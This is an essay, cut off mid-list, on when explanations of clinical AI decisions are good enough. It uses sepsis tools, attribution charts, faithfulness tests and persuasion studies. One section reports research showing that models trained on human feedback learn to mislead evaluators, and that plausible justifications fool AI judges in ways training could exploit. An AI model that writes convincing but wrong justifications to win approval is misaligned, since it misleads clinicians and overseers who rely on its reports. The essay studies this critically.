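# When is an explanation of an AI decision good enough? Standards in medicine and other high-stakes settings

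## What an AI explanation is and what it would take for one to be enough

An explanation of an AI decision is information a person receives about why an AI system produced a particular output. In medicine, the subject comes up mainly with clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician a recommendation, a risk estimate or a diagnosis for a particular patient. Much of this software uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from thousands of past patient records instead of following rules written by hand. The clinician who has to act on the output often cannot see how the software produced it, and whether that matters is disputed. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against the need for explanations in clinical AI and found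 no consensus and no movement towards one over time. They also found no universal definition of "explainability", which probably made consensus harder to reach.

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man is in intensive care with pneumonia and suspected sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. He has had two litres of fluid, but his blood pressure is still low. The hospital's decision-support system recommends starting norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). The doctor hesitates because she would have tried more fluid first. She opens the explanation and reads that the main factors were low blood pressure, fast breathing and high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. She then agrees with the recommendation and starts the drug.

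Her agreement shows that she changed her mind, but not that the explanation was good enough, because she might have changed it just as readily over bad advice. The patient's recovery would not show that the explanation was good enough either, since patients can recover despite poor treatment or die despite good treatment. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) points out that sepsis is so complex that the effect of a treatment on any one patient is largely unknowable.

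The case is invented, but American hospitals already use software to detect sepsis. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a tool from Johns Hopkins University that several health systems had used since 2023. Sepsis affects more than 1.7 million adults a year in the United States, according to figures Sivaraman and colleagues cite, and clinicians vary widely in how they treat it.

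### Why many models cannot be read directly

The workings of these systems are usually neither secret nor mysterious. Blackman and Veerapen note that engineers can, strictly speaking, completely describe the inner workings of even the most complex program. But the description may be too long and complicated for any human to understand.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorised in April 2024, is an example. According to the FDA's summary of the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the software runs up to 22 measurements from the patient's record through 1,000 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the respiratory rate is above a certain value and, if so, whether the patient is over a certain age. Each tree is built from a different random sample of past patients. The software averages the 1,000 answers and then adjusts the result.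 A doctor could print out all the trees and check every step but still struggle to say why a particular patient scored high, because each measurement appears in many places and its effect depends on the questions around it.

Neural networks are even harder to explain. Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University's hospital, uses one to recalculate every adult patient's risk of sepsis each hour. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues built and studied the tool. They made no deliberate effort to explain its output because they thought users could not take in the whole model or reliably follow how its inputs led to its outputs (*The Human Body is a Black Box*, 2019).

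The AI Clinician, the treatment recommender that Sivaraman and colleagues showed to intensive care staff, is opaque in a different way. It sorts patients into 750 "states" by statistical similarity, then uses past records to estimate which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose would most reduce deaths in each state. The procedure is easy enough to describe, but doctors have no ready way of thinking about the states, because they are statistical clusters rather than diagnoses.

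Developers can get around the problem in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, whose whole calculation is simple enough for a person to follow, or they can keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate calculation produces after the model has run.

### What the doctor might see

Here is what the main kinds of explanation could look like for the man with pneumonia. All the figures are invented.

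| Kind of explanation | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Towards a vasopressor: systolic pressure 84, lactate 4.1, respiratory rate 28. Against: creatinine 0.9, platelets 240. |
| Heat map | His chest X-ray, with the lower right lung coloured red. |
| Similar past cases | Of 212 earlier patients in a similar condition, 130 received a vasopressor at this point. |
| Counterfactual | Had lactate been 1.8 instead of 4.1, the recommendation would have been more fluid. |
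| Written reasons from a language model | "His pressure remains low after two litres of fluid and his lactate is raised, which suggests septic shock. More fluid may worsen his breathing." |
| Interpretable scoring rule | Pressure still low after fluid: 2 points. Lactate above 2: 1 point. New confusion: 0 of 1. Total 3; the rule recommends a vasopressor at 3 or more. |

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. The ImmunoScore uses a common method called SHAP, which borrows from game theory a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. The method starts from a baseline, the average score in the training data, and gives each input a positive or negative contribution, so that

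patient's score = baseline + sum of the contributions.

The FDA's summary includes a sample screen for a patient who scored 92 out of 100. The screen lists a respiratory rate of 63 and a systolic pressure of 77 among the inputs that increase the risk, and a white-cell count of 11.5 among those that decrease it. The white-cell count may puzzle a doctor, because it is slightly high and a high count usually suggests infection. The summary warns that the relationship between inputs and output can be complex. The contributions are also estimates, which the software gets from 100 rounds of random simulation.

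Designers make choices about explanations that the reader never sees. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of attribution method can change what a chart appears to show, and report that their methods gave shorter and more "clinically sensible" charts than the alternatives did. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) describes a system that also attributes its predictions to phrases in the clinical notes, such as "denies pain", and drops any factor weaker than a fifth of the strongest, which makes the list easier to read but incomplete. Designers also choose what period an explanation covers. *Before the Clinic* (2025) argues that intensive care explanations should pick out changes, such as a six-hour decline in a patient's consciousness score, whereas many displays flag only the latest value.

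A heat map is feature attribution for images, and Blackman and Veerapen call it the prototypical explanation in clinical AI. The colour marks the regions that mattered to the output, but the radiologist has to guess what the model detected there.

Sivaraman and colleagues tried summarising similar past cases in a chart. It ranked five treatments by the model's estimate of their value and coloured each bar by how often clinicians had chosen that treatment for similar patients. This shows the doctor how unusual the advice is and roughly how much data it is based on. However, the model's grouping determines which patients count as similar.

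Counterfactuals identify the changes in a patient's measurements that would flip the prediction. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) proposes that they could also guide treatment by suggesting alternative courses of care. This seems to require further evidence, because "Had lactate been lower, the output would have been different" describes the model and doesn't show that lowering lactate would help the patient.

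A language model's written reasons are the easiest to read and the closest to what a colleague might say at the bedside. But they can be fluent without having played any part in the recommendation, and researchers have had to devise separate tests to check whether they did. This is hardly a concern with the scoring rule, because the explanation is the calculation. The doctor can redo it in her head and see that new confusion would have added a point, and she can also see that the rule is crude.

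Most of these explanations may also answer a question that the doctor did not ask. The attribution chart in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues explained why the model had placed a patient in a particular state. The hesitating doctor wanted to know why a vasopressor scored better than fluid in that state, which the chart did not explain.

### One output, the whole system, and its track record

Everything in the table concerns one output for one patient. A general account of how a system works can look quite different, and it is a poor guide to what influenced a particular output. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues ranked the ImmunoScore's inputs by their average influence across the 2,366 patients in its development group. Procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection), respiratory rate and systolic pressure ranked highest,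 while sodium and chloride ranked near the bottom. Yet sodium and chloride are both among the seven inputs shown on the specimen screen as raising that patient's risk.

Transparency about a model's data and accuracy is also different from an explanation of its decisions. The Duke team gave clinicians a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, styled after a drug label, with the model's purpose, its accuracy in tests and warnings, including one against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. The sheet also states that the model gives no rationale for its high risk scores. The published account reports a positive predictive value of 20% at the high-risk threshold, so about one in five flagged patients was a true case. That figure is useful to clinicians, but it doesn't explain any single alert.

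Transparency also covers what a model's terms mean. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, call this semantic transparency, and cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury among models meant to predict it. Experts also disagree on how to diagnose sepsis, so a doctor who reads "high risk of sepsis" needs to know which definition the model uses.

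Validation means testing a system's accuracy and effects on cases it was not built on, ideally in the place where it will be used. Bhargava and colleagues tested the ImmunoScore on 698 patients from hospitals not involved in its development. The area under the curve was 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 81% of the time. The "very high" risk category had a likelihood ratio of 8.3, meaning that a result in that category multiplies the odds of sepsis by 8.3. About 22% of these patients had sepsis, so a "very high" result means a chance of roughly 70%. A doctor who read the specimen patient's score of 92 as a 92% chance of sepsis would considerably overestimate the risk, and the list of contributing factors would not correct her mistake. The FDA's summary warns against reading the score this way.

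### What the explanation did to the doctor

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems right to the person reading it. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Pierce and colleagues mention an algorithm that classifies lung disease partly by the type of X-ray machine, which has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose the hospital's system had similarly responded to the portable machine that staff use for patients too ill to move. A screen listing low blood pressure, high lactate and fast breathing would still have looked sensible to the doctor, even though it left out the machine.

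Persuasion is a change in a person's belief or choice towards the AI's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. One can change without the other. Among the 24 clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations raised confidence but did not appear to change how often clinicians followed the advice. The sample was small, and the team chose cases where the AI departed from what clinicians usually did.

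Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The doctor was persuaded, but the reliance was appropriate only if norepinephrine was the right choice. Measuring appropriate reliance takes many cases with known answers.

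### Enough for whom, for what, and at what cost

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on who needs it and what for. The FDA's announcement of joint transparency principles with its Canadian and British counterparts, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, names providers, patients and payors among those who need information about a device. A doctor at the bedside has a few minutes to make a decision. Pierce and colleagues suggest that a sufficient explanation for her is one that gives "enough justification to do or not do something". The patient or his family may want to know what a drug could do to him and whether anyone considered his other illnesses. A regulator wants to know how the system performs across thousands of patients and has little use for one patient's chart. A court, perhaps years later, would ask whether the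 doctor acted reasonably given the information she had.

Even the same reader may want an explanation for different purposes. Pierce and colleagues cite four: to justify decisions, to give users control, to improve models and to gain new insights. They also distinguish today's patient, who needs the right treatment, from future patients, who benefit if researchers learn why it works. An explanation can serve one purpose well and fail at another. If the screen had shown that the recommendation depended on the portable X-ray machine, the explanation would have been very useful to the engineers who had to fix the system but would not have convinced any doctor.

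The harm an error could do also matters. In its order authorising the ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) listed unnecessary treatment among the risks when the software rates a patient's risk too high, and delayed or ineffective treatment when it rates the risk too low. For sepsis, Bayesian Health (2026), the company that sells the Johns Hopkins system, cites a drop in survival of up to 7.6 percent for each hour without treatment. An explanation that takes long to read can therefore do harm by delaying treatment.

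How much explanation is needed also depends on what people do in response to the output. At Duke, a high risk score led a nurse to phone the responsible doctor, who then decided whether to treat. A false alarm meant an unnecessary phone call, and a bare score may well be enough for that. Bayesian Health puts the prevalence of sepsis at 2 to 4 percent across acute care and 20 to 40 percent among patients whom clinicians already suspect of having it, so a system that screens everyone will tend to raise more false alarms for each true case than one used only on suspected cases. The same bare score seems a much weaker reason to start norepinephrine.

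A sufficiency standard is a rule that says when an explanation is good enough for a stated person, purpose and decision. Five of them compete in the debate over medical AI:

1. An explanation is enough when it convinces the clinician who has to act on the output.
2. An explanation is enough when it correctly reports what the model did to reach the output.
3. A clinician needs no explanation of the output once validation has shown that the system is accurate enough for the task.
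4. An explanation is enough when it allows the clinician to justify the decision and the patient to contest it, which means challenging it on specific grounds and having someone reconsider it.
5. An explanation is enough when clinicians who have it make better decisions than they would without it.

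## The view that an explanation suffices when it convinces the clinician

On this view, the explanation in the sepsis case was good enough because the doctor read it and then started norepinephrine. This standard has a practical basis, though it may seem too easy to meet. A clinician at the bedside has to make a decision, usually soon, and an explanation that leaves her undecided does little to help her or the patient.

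### A quotation that seems to state the view

Blackman and Veerapen quote a sentence from Pierce and colleagues about "enough justification to do or not do something". In its original context, that justification comes from accuracy, although the sentence on its own could mean that an explanation is sufficient once the doctor feels ready to act. Pierce and colleagues describe a clinician in a busy intensive care unit who receives an interpretation of a patient's data, and they argue that the interpretation's accuracy justifies her in acting on it. They add that she would be justified even if the framework behind the recommendation turned out to be wrong, provided that the system was more accurate than any other tool she had.

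Blackman and Veerapen use the sentence in the same way. They cite it against the claim that clinicians need explanations in order to answer for their decisions, and they join it with an ellipsis to a later line in which Pierce and colleagues call accuracy a "necessary and sufficient basis" for responsible use. So the quotation supports the view that proven accuracy is enough. Its key word is "justification", which a doctor can have or lack however sure she feels.

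### Why conviction might be enough

A better case for the view starts from pragmatic theories of explanation, which hold that whether something explains depends on who is asking and what they want to know. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and noted that such questions usually contain a hidden contrast. "Why norepinephrine?" could mean "why norepinephrine and not more fluid?" or "why now and not in an hour?", and a good answer to one may be useless for the other. *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* applies a similar idea to medical software, sorting explanations by the question each one answers. One of those questions is "Why choose option A over option B that I typically choose?", which is roughly what the hesitating doctor wanted to know.

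If an explanation has to answer someone's question, the obvious sign that it has succeeded is that the person stops asking. The clinicians' views in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a qualitative study, are consistent with this view. Junior clinicians may want detailed explanations because they are still learning to reason about patients. Senior clinicians may look at an explanation mainly when the output differs from what they expected, and they then need to decide whether to change their minds.

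Pragmatic theories, however, don't go as far as the persuasion view. Van Fraassen also asked whether an answer was likely to be true and whether it favoured what happened over the alternatives. Even with these tests, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), his theory restricted relevance so little that almost anything could explain almost anything. The objection is much stronger against the persuasion view, which drops these tests and asks only whether the questioner is satisfied.

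The practical argument is that advice helps no patient if clinicians ignore it. Sivaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that models for treating sepsis could cut deaths from around 13% to around 5%. The figure is speculative because researchers have evaluated such models only on past records, but any benefit would depend on clinicians acting on the recommendations. Clinicians also want a credible trial before they trust a system, but a trial can only show what the system's advice achieves if clinicians follow it, so some clinicians have to be convinced before that evidence exists.

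The practical argument does seem to show that good advice needs to convince someone, but it doesn't show that an explanation is good because it convinces. Persuasion makes clinicians more likely to follow the system's recommendations, including bad ones that would harm no patient if ignored. Its value therefore depends entirely on whether the recommendations are right.

### What intensive care clinicians did with explained advice

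Sivaraman and colleagues also show that it can be hard to tell whether an explanation has convinced anyone. Each of their 24 clinicians decided how to treat four patients from real hospital records. They had no AI advice for one patient, only a written recommendation for another, a recommendation with an attribution chart for a third, and a recommendation with a chart comparing five treatments for the last.

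On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the system's advice 0.83 points more useful with the attribution chart than without it, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. Yet they chose exactly what the system recommended about 42% of the time with or without the chart. Clinicians who saw no recommendation made the same choice 33% of the time. The chart therefore seems to have convinced clinicians that the tool was useful without making them more likely to follow its recommendations. Anyone who holds the persuasion view has to say whether an explanation should convince clinicians that the tool is useful or convince them to follow its advice.

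These numbers are weak evidence because there were only 24 decisions under each condition. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, each with more information than the last, so growing familiarity may account for some of the higher ratings.

In recordings of clinicians thinking aloud, seven of the 24 ignored the system in every decision. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, which meant accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or delaying part of the plan. One clinician didn't really disagree with a small dose of norepinephrine but would have given fluid first and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. It isn't clear whether that clinician was convinced. Sivaraman and colleagues think negotiation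 comes closest to appropriate reliance in this setting, but they couldn't confirm this because none of the four cases had a known right answer.

The AI's advice may also have influenced clinicians without persuading them to follow it. Without the AI, 63% of decisions matched what most of the senior doctors chose unaided. With it, 50% did. But of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the AI's. The differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, some clinicians moved away from usual practice and made decisions that neither their senior colleagues nor the AI recommended.

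### Being caused to agree and having a reason to agree

A doctor can agree with a recommendation because of things like tiredness, deference or a confident tone. A reason differs from these causes because it bears on whether the recommendation is right. Two reactions in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues show how much a cause of agreement can differ from a reason for it.

One clinician looked at the chart comparing treatments, asked whether a higher score meant that patients had had better outcomes, and said, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that". The score was only the model's estimate, but the clinician seems to have taken it for a record of what had happened to patients, and so counted it as independent support for the model's advice.

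Another clinician saw an attribution chart that listed a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear. The clinician could not see why a low level should favour fluid over a vasopressor, and rejected the AI's recommendation. The objection was sensible, but the chart explained only how the model had grouped the patient, not the treatment recommendation.

If an explanation suffices when it convinces the clinician, then the first chart was a sufficient explanation and the second was not, regardless of which treatment would have helped the patient.

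The invented sepsis case has the same weakness. Low blood pressure, fast breathing and high lactate show that the man is seriously ill and needs treatment quickly, but they don't favour norepinephrine over more fluid. The same list could have appeared under the opposite recommendation. The doctor changed her mind after reading it, though it's hard to say what in it justified the change.

### Wrong suggestions persuade without an explanation

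An AI system can sway an expert without giving any explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. Some of the suggestions were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
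|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Still, the 60-point gap among the inexperienced readers is very large, and the 37-point gap among the very experienced is also worrying. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing, and concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such harms are in practice.

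Doctors were convinced by a category alone, which is a problem for the persuasion view. A defender could reply that the standard does not apply because a category is not an explanation. Even so, a doctor's agreement after reading an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation convinced her, because she might have agreed with the recommendation alone. To find out, we would need to compare her with similar doctors who saw only the recommendation.

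### More reliance without more accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that kind of comparison with 320 members of the public. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. One group in each half saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

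Before collecting the data, Marusich and colleagues had registered their hypotheses. They expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and answer less accurately. Neither happened quite as they expected:

- Accuracy showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44).
- People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03).
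- The mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, which fell short of significance.
- The extremely persuasive explanations added nothing, and reliance seemed to tail off.

The neutral explanations therefore met the persuasion view's standard but did not improve people's answers, even though they increased reliance on an AI that was right roughly 70% of the time. The researchers found a likely reason in an exploratory analysis, which counts for less because they had not planned it in advance. Much of the extra reliance occurred in cases where the AI was wrong, and people who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when to reject it.

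Other exploratory results weakly support the same conclusion. People took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared. About 23% of those who read a persuasive explanation of either kind did better than the AI, compared with about 31% of the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The participants were not clinicians and had nothing at stake beyond a small fixed payment. Trials that give clinicians the same advice with and without explanations are a better guide to medicine. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off, so their failure does not show that people resist persuasion in general. The neutral text should worry a hospital more, because nobody designed it to manipulate and a well-meaning developer would probably choose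 that sort of explanation.

### What happens when approval is the target

The explanations discussed so far have persuaded more or less by accident, but developers can also train a system in a way that rewards persuasion, often without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people rate a model's answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The ratings record whether the answers convinced the raters, so the training rewards a model both for being right more often and for giving wrong answers that raters fail to catch.

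Wen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people limited time to judge a model's answers to difficult reading questions and programming tasks. After the model was trained on human feedback, evaluators approved of its answers more, though the answers were no more correct, and they accepted wrong answers more often. The models are now old, but a more capable model might also write better defences of its wrong answers, even if it made fewer errors.

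Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive in political conversations also tended to make their claims less accurate. Political argument is very different from sepsis treatment, but in both cases a developer who measures success by changed minds may end up with worse information.

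Developers now often use AI models in place of human raters, and these automated judges have a similar weakness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each model saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that models often misinterpret. For each question, the researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only its explanation.

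Without an explanation, the judges rejected only 42.4% of wrong answers on average. With a plain justification, they rejected 29.7%. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques were no more convincing, with 29.9% of wrong answers rejected. Marusich and colleagues similarly found that ordinary reasons were as effective as rhetoric with people. Padding the answer with empty text did not make the judges more accepting, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much less so. They responded to reasons that fitted the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

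The explanations also made judges less likely to reject correct answers, so Cai and colleagues asked whether the judges had become better at telling right from wrong or simply readier to say yes. They used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating these effects:

discriminability = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

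Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A judge with higher discriminability separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably, and a judge with a lower criterion accepts answers more readily. With plain justifications, the judges mostly became more willing to accept answers. Their criterion fell by 0.39 on average, a clear change, while their discriminability rose by less than 0.1, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

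Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. Both rejected wrong answers slightly more often when they saw explanations, and Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a separate set of questions, however, explanations misled Luna as they had the others.

Cai and colleagues did not train any model against these judges, so they did not show that such training produces misleading explanations. But if a judge accepts more wrong answers when they come with a plausible justification, a model in training can earn a higher score by supplying one. A hospital that chose its software by asking which explanations clinicians found most convincing would create a similar incentive for vendors, though it would act more slowly.

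### Convincing an informed sceptic

The best reply to these objections is that the wrong people judged the explanations. A defender could say that an explanation is sufficient when it would convince an informed sceptic, and when the explanation offered for wrong advice would not have convinced her. This standard improves on the original view because it excludes the radiologists who went along with a wrong category. It also excludes the list of factors in the sepsis case if the same list would have served equally well for the opposite advice.

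The second condition resembles Robert Nozick's condition for knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. The condition also makes the standard measurable, at least in principle, because we can compare how often an explanation convinces when the advice is right and when it is wrong. On the averages that Cai and colleagues report, judges without explanations accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.33. With plain justifications, the figures were 87.4% and 70.3%, and the multiplier fell to about 1.24. The explanations met the original standard because they won more agreement, but they failed the amended one because each agreement was slightly weaker evidence that the answer was right than it had been without them.

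It is less clear who the sceptic is. Experience only partly protected the radiologists, and Sánchez also cites a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians trained in the strengths and limits of AI. Knowing the right answer may not be enough either. The judges in Cai and colleagues' study answered one set of easy questions correctly 93% of the time, yet persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling people to be sceptical doesn't reliably make them so. Instructing ten of the judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average, but one judge improved by almost 23 percentage points while another got slightly worse.

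These were AI models, and a good intensive care doctor may well be harder to fool. She is also likely to check the patient, which the models could not do. Eleven of the clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would want more information from the bedside before deciding. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluid, he or she would go into the room, raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and do an ultrasound. An informed sceptic ought to behave this way. But if the examination settles the question, then the examination justified the treatment, and the explanation only prompted the doctor to do it.

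Even a well-informed sceptic can only judge an explanation by what is known at the time. Pierce and colleagues give the example of dopamine, which increases urine flow. Doctors used to give it to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and their reasoning was physiologically plausible. Randomised trials then linked it to more kidney injury and higher mortality. Before the trials, an informed sceptic might well have accepted the explanation, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

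Under the amended standard, conviction no longer makes an explanation sufficient. It matters only as a sign that the advice is right, and only in someone whose conviction reliably depends on whether the advice is right. The practical argument for the original view also weakens, because the clinician on duty is the one who has to act, and she may be unmoved by an explanation that would convince an ideal sceptic or convinced by a worthless one.

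It also becomes impossible to tell from one doctor's reaction whether an explanation was good enough. Judging that would require a set of cases in which the advice was sometimes wrong, the system's explanation for each one, and an independent way of knowing which advice was wrong. Mammograms can provide this evidence because later tests show who had cancer. The four sepsis cases could not, because nobody knows what would have happened to those patients on the other treatment.

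## The view that an explanation must match what the model did

On the second standard, an explanation is good enough when it correctly reports what the model did to reach its output, whether or not the doctor finds it convincing. Because the explanation is a claim about a computer program, an engineer can often test it by running the program again with different inputs, even though nobody may ever know whether norepinephrine was the right choice for a particular patient.

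The main argument for this standard is that reasons that did not produce an output cannot reveal a fault in it. Suppose again that the recommendation depended on the portable X-ray machine, while the screen listed low blood pressure, fast breathing and high lactate. The doctor can check all three against the monitor and the blood results, find them correct, and still not find the mistake. The list may even give her a reason to stop looking.

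In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) cites a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which described the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. A heat map that accurately showed what the network used would have coloured the word, and even someone without medical training could have seen that something was wrong.

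### Separating faithful explanations from persuasive ones

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. If the format is a ten-level decision tree, for example, no other ten-level tree would match the model better. A persuasive explanation matches the model less closely in order to suit the reader. Even shortening an explanation to make it readable counts as persuasion in this sense, so a persuasive explanation need not be dishonest.

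People tend to trust explanations that fit what they already believe. Herman worried that if researchers score explanations by how users react, they will favour the ones that match users' beliefs, including mistaken beliefs, and that later researchers will copy the methods that scored best.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and added that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

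They illustrate the rule with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Readers would soon learn to distrust explanations that highlight punctuation, and they would make better decisions, although every explanation misreported what the system had done. So convincing readers or improving their decisions doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

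Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that researchers would probably never find perfect faithfulness. They called for a graded measure of when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for a certain task, or even for a single input, but the field has not settled on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

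### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid the problem by using only models that don't need a separate explanation. She treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the hospital could use it in place of the original. Since nobody does this, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

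An explanation can agree with a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produced them. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation based on race could predict the model's outputs fairly well, even though the model never used race.

Rudin therefore recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She disputes the usual objection that they are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often insignificant when the data consist of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. She also cites a three-line rule based on age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than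 130 factors.

Her conclusion about explanations seems too strong. It holds for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but an explanation of one output need not do that. For example, "Without the portable machine, the recommendation would have been more fluid" could be exactly true of one patient and tell us little about the next. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make a more careful claim, that a post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If its faithfulness is unknown, the question is whether anyone can test it.

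Rudin's practical advice is harder to dismiss, at least for sepsis, because the Sepsis ImmunoScore uses ordinary clinical measurements, the kind of data on which she expects simple models to do well. She proposes that no one deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. A hospital could ask a vendor for that figure even if no law required it.

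X-rays are a harder case. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks developers can build some forms of it in. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) say in *Anchors* that almost no interpretable system of rules is suitable for images or text. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must itself be tested. For example, researchers once treated a network's attention weights, which show how heavily it draws on each word, as a direct view of its reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that. A short scoring rule is easy to test because the doctor can add up the points.

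### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, an engineer can remove them and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this test, called erasure, and two measures based on it:

comprehensiveness = score with all inputs − score without the named inputs

sufficiency = score with all inputs − score with only the named inputs

For a faithful explanation, the first number should be large and the second close to zero.

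Suppose the sepsis system gives norepinephrine a score between 0 and 1 and recommends it above 0.5. The man's score is 0.82. The engineer replaces his blood pressure, breathing rate and lactate with average values, and the score falls only to 0.79, so comprehensiveness is 0.03. She then restores those three values and replaces everything else, including the type of X-ray machine. The score drops to 0.31, so sufficiency is 0.51. The explanation fails on both measures. When she changes only the machine type, the score falls to 0.35 and the system no longer recommends norepinephrine, which shows that the fault is its reliance on the machine type.

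The test works less well when inputs can substitute for each other. If a model recommends a vasopressor whenever blood pressure is low or lactate is high, and a patient has both, removing either one alone does not change the recommendation. An engineer who removed inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Heat maps and lists of factors are usually based on the assumption that each input contributes separately, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing.

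Replacing values also creates unrealistic patients. A man in shock with normal blood pressure and normal lactate may resemble nobody in the training data, so the model's output for him may be weak evidence of how it handles real people.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps by damaging the model instead of the input. A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the network has learned. A heat map that explains the network should therefore change when the weights do. The test has four steps:

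1. Produce a heat map for an image with the trained network.
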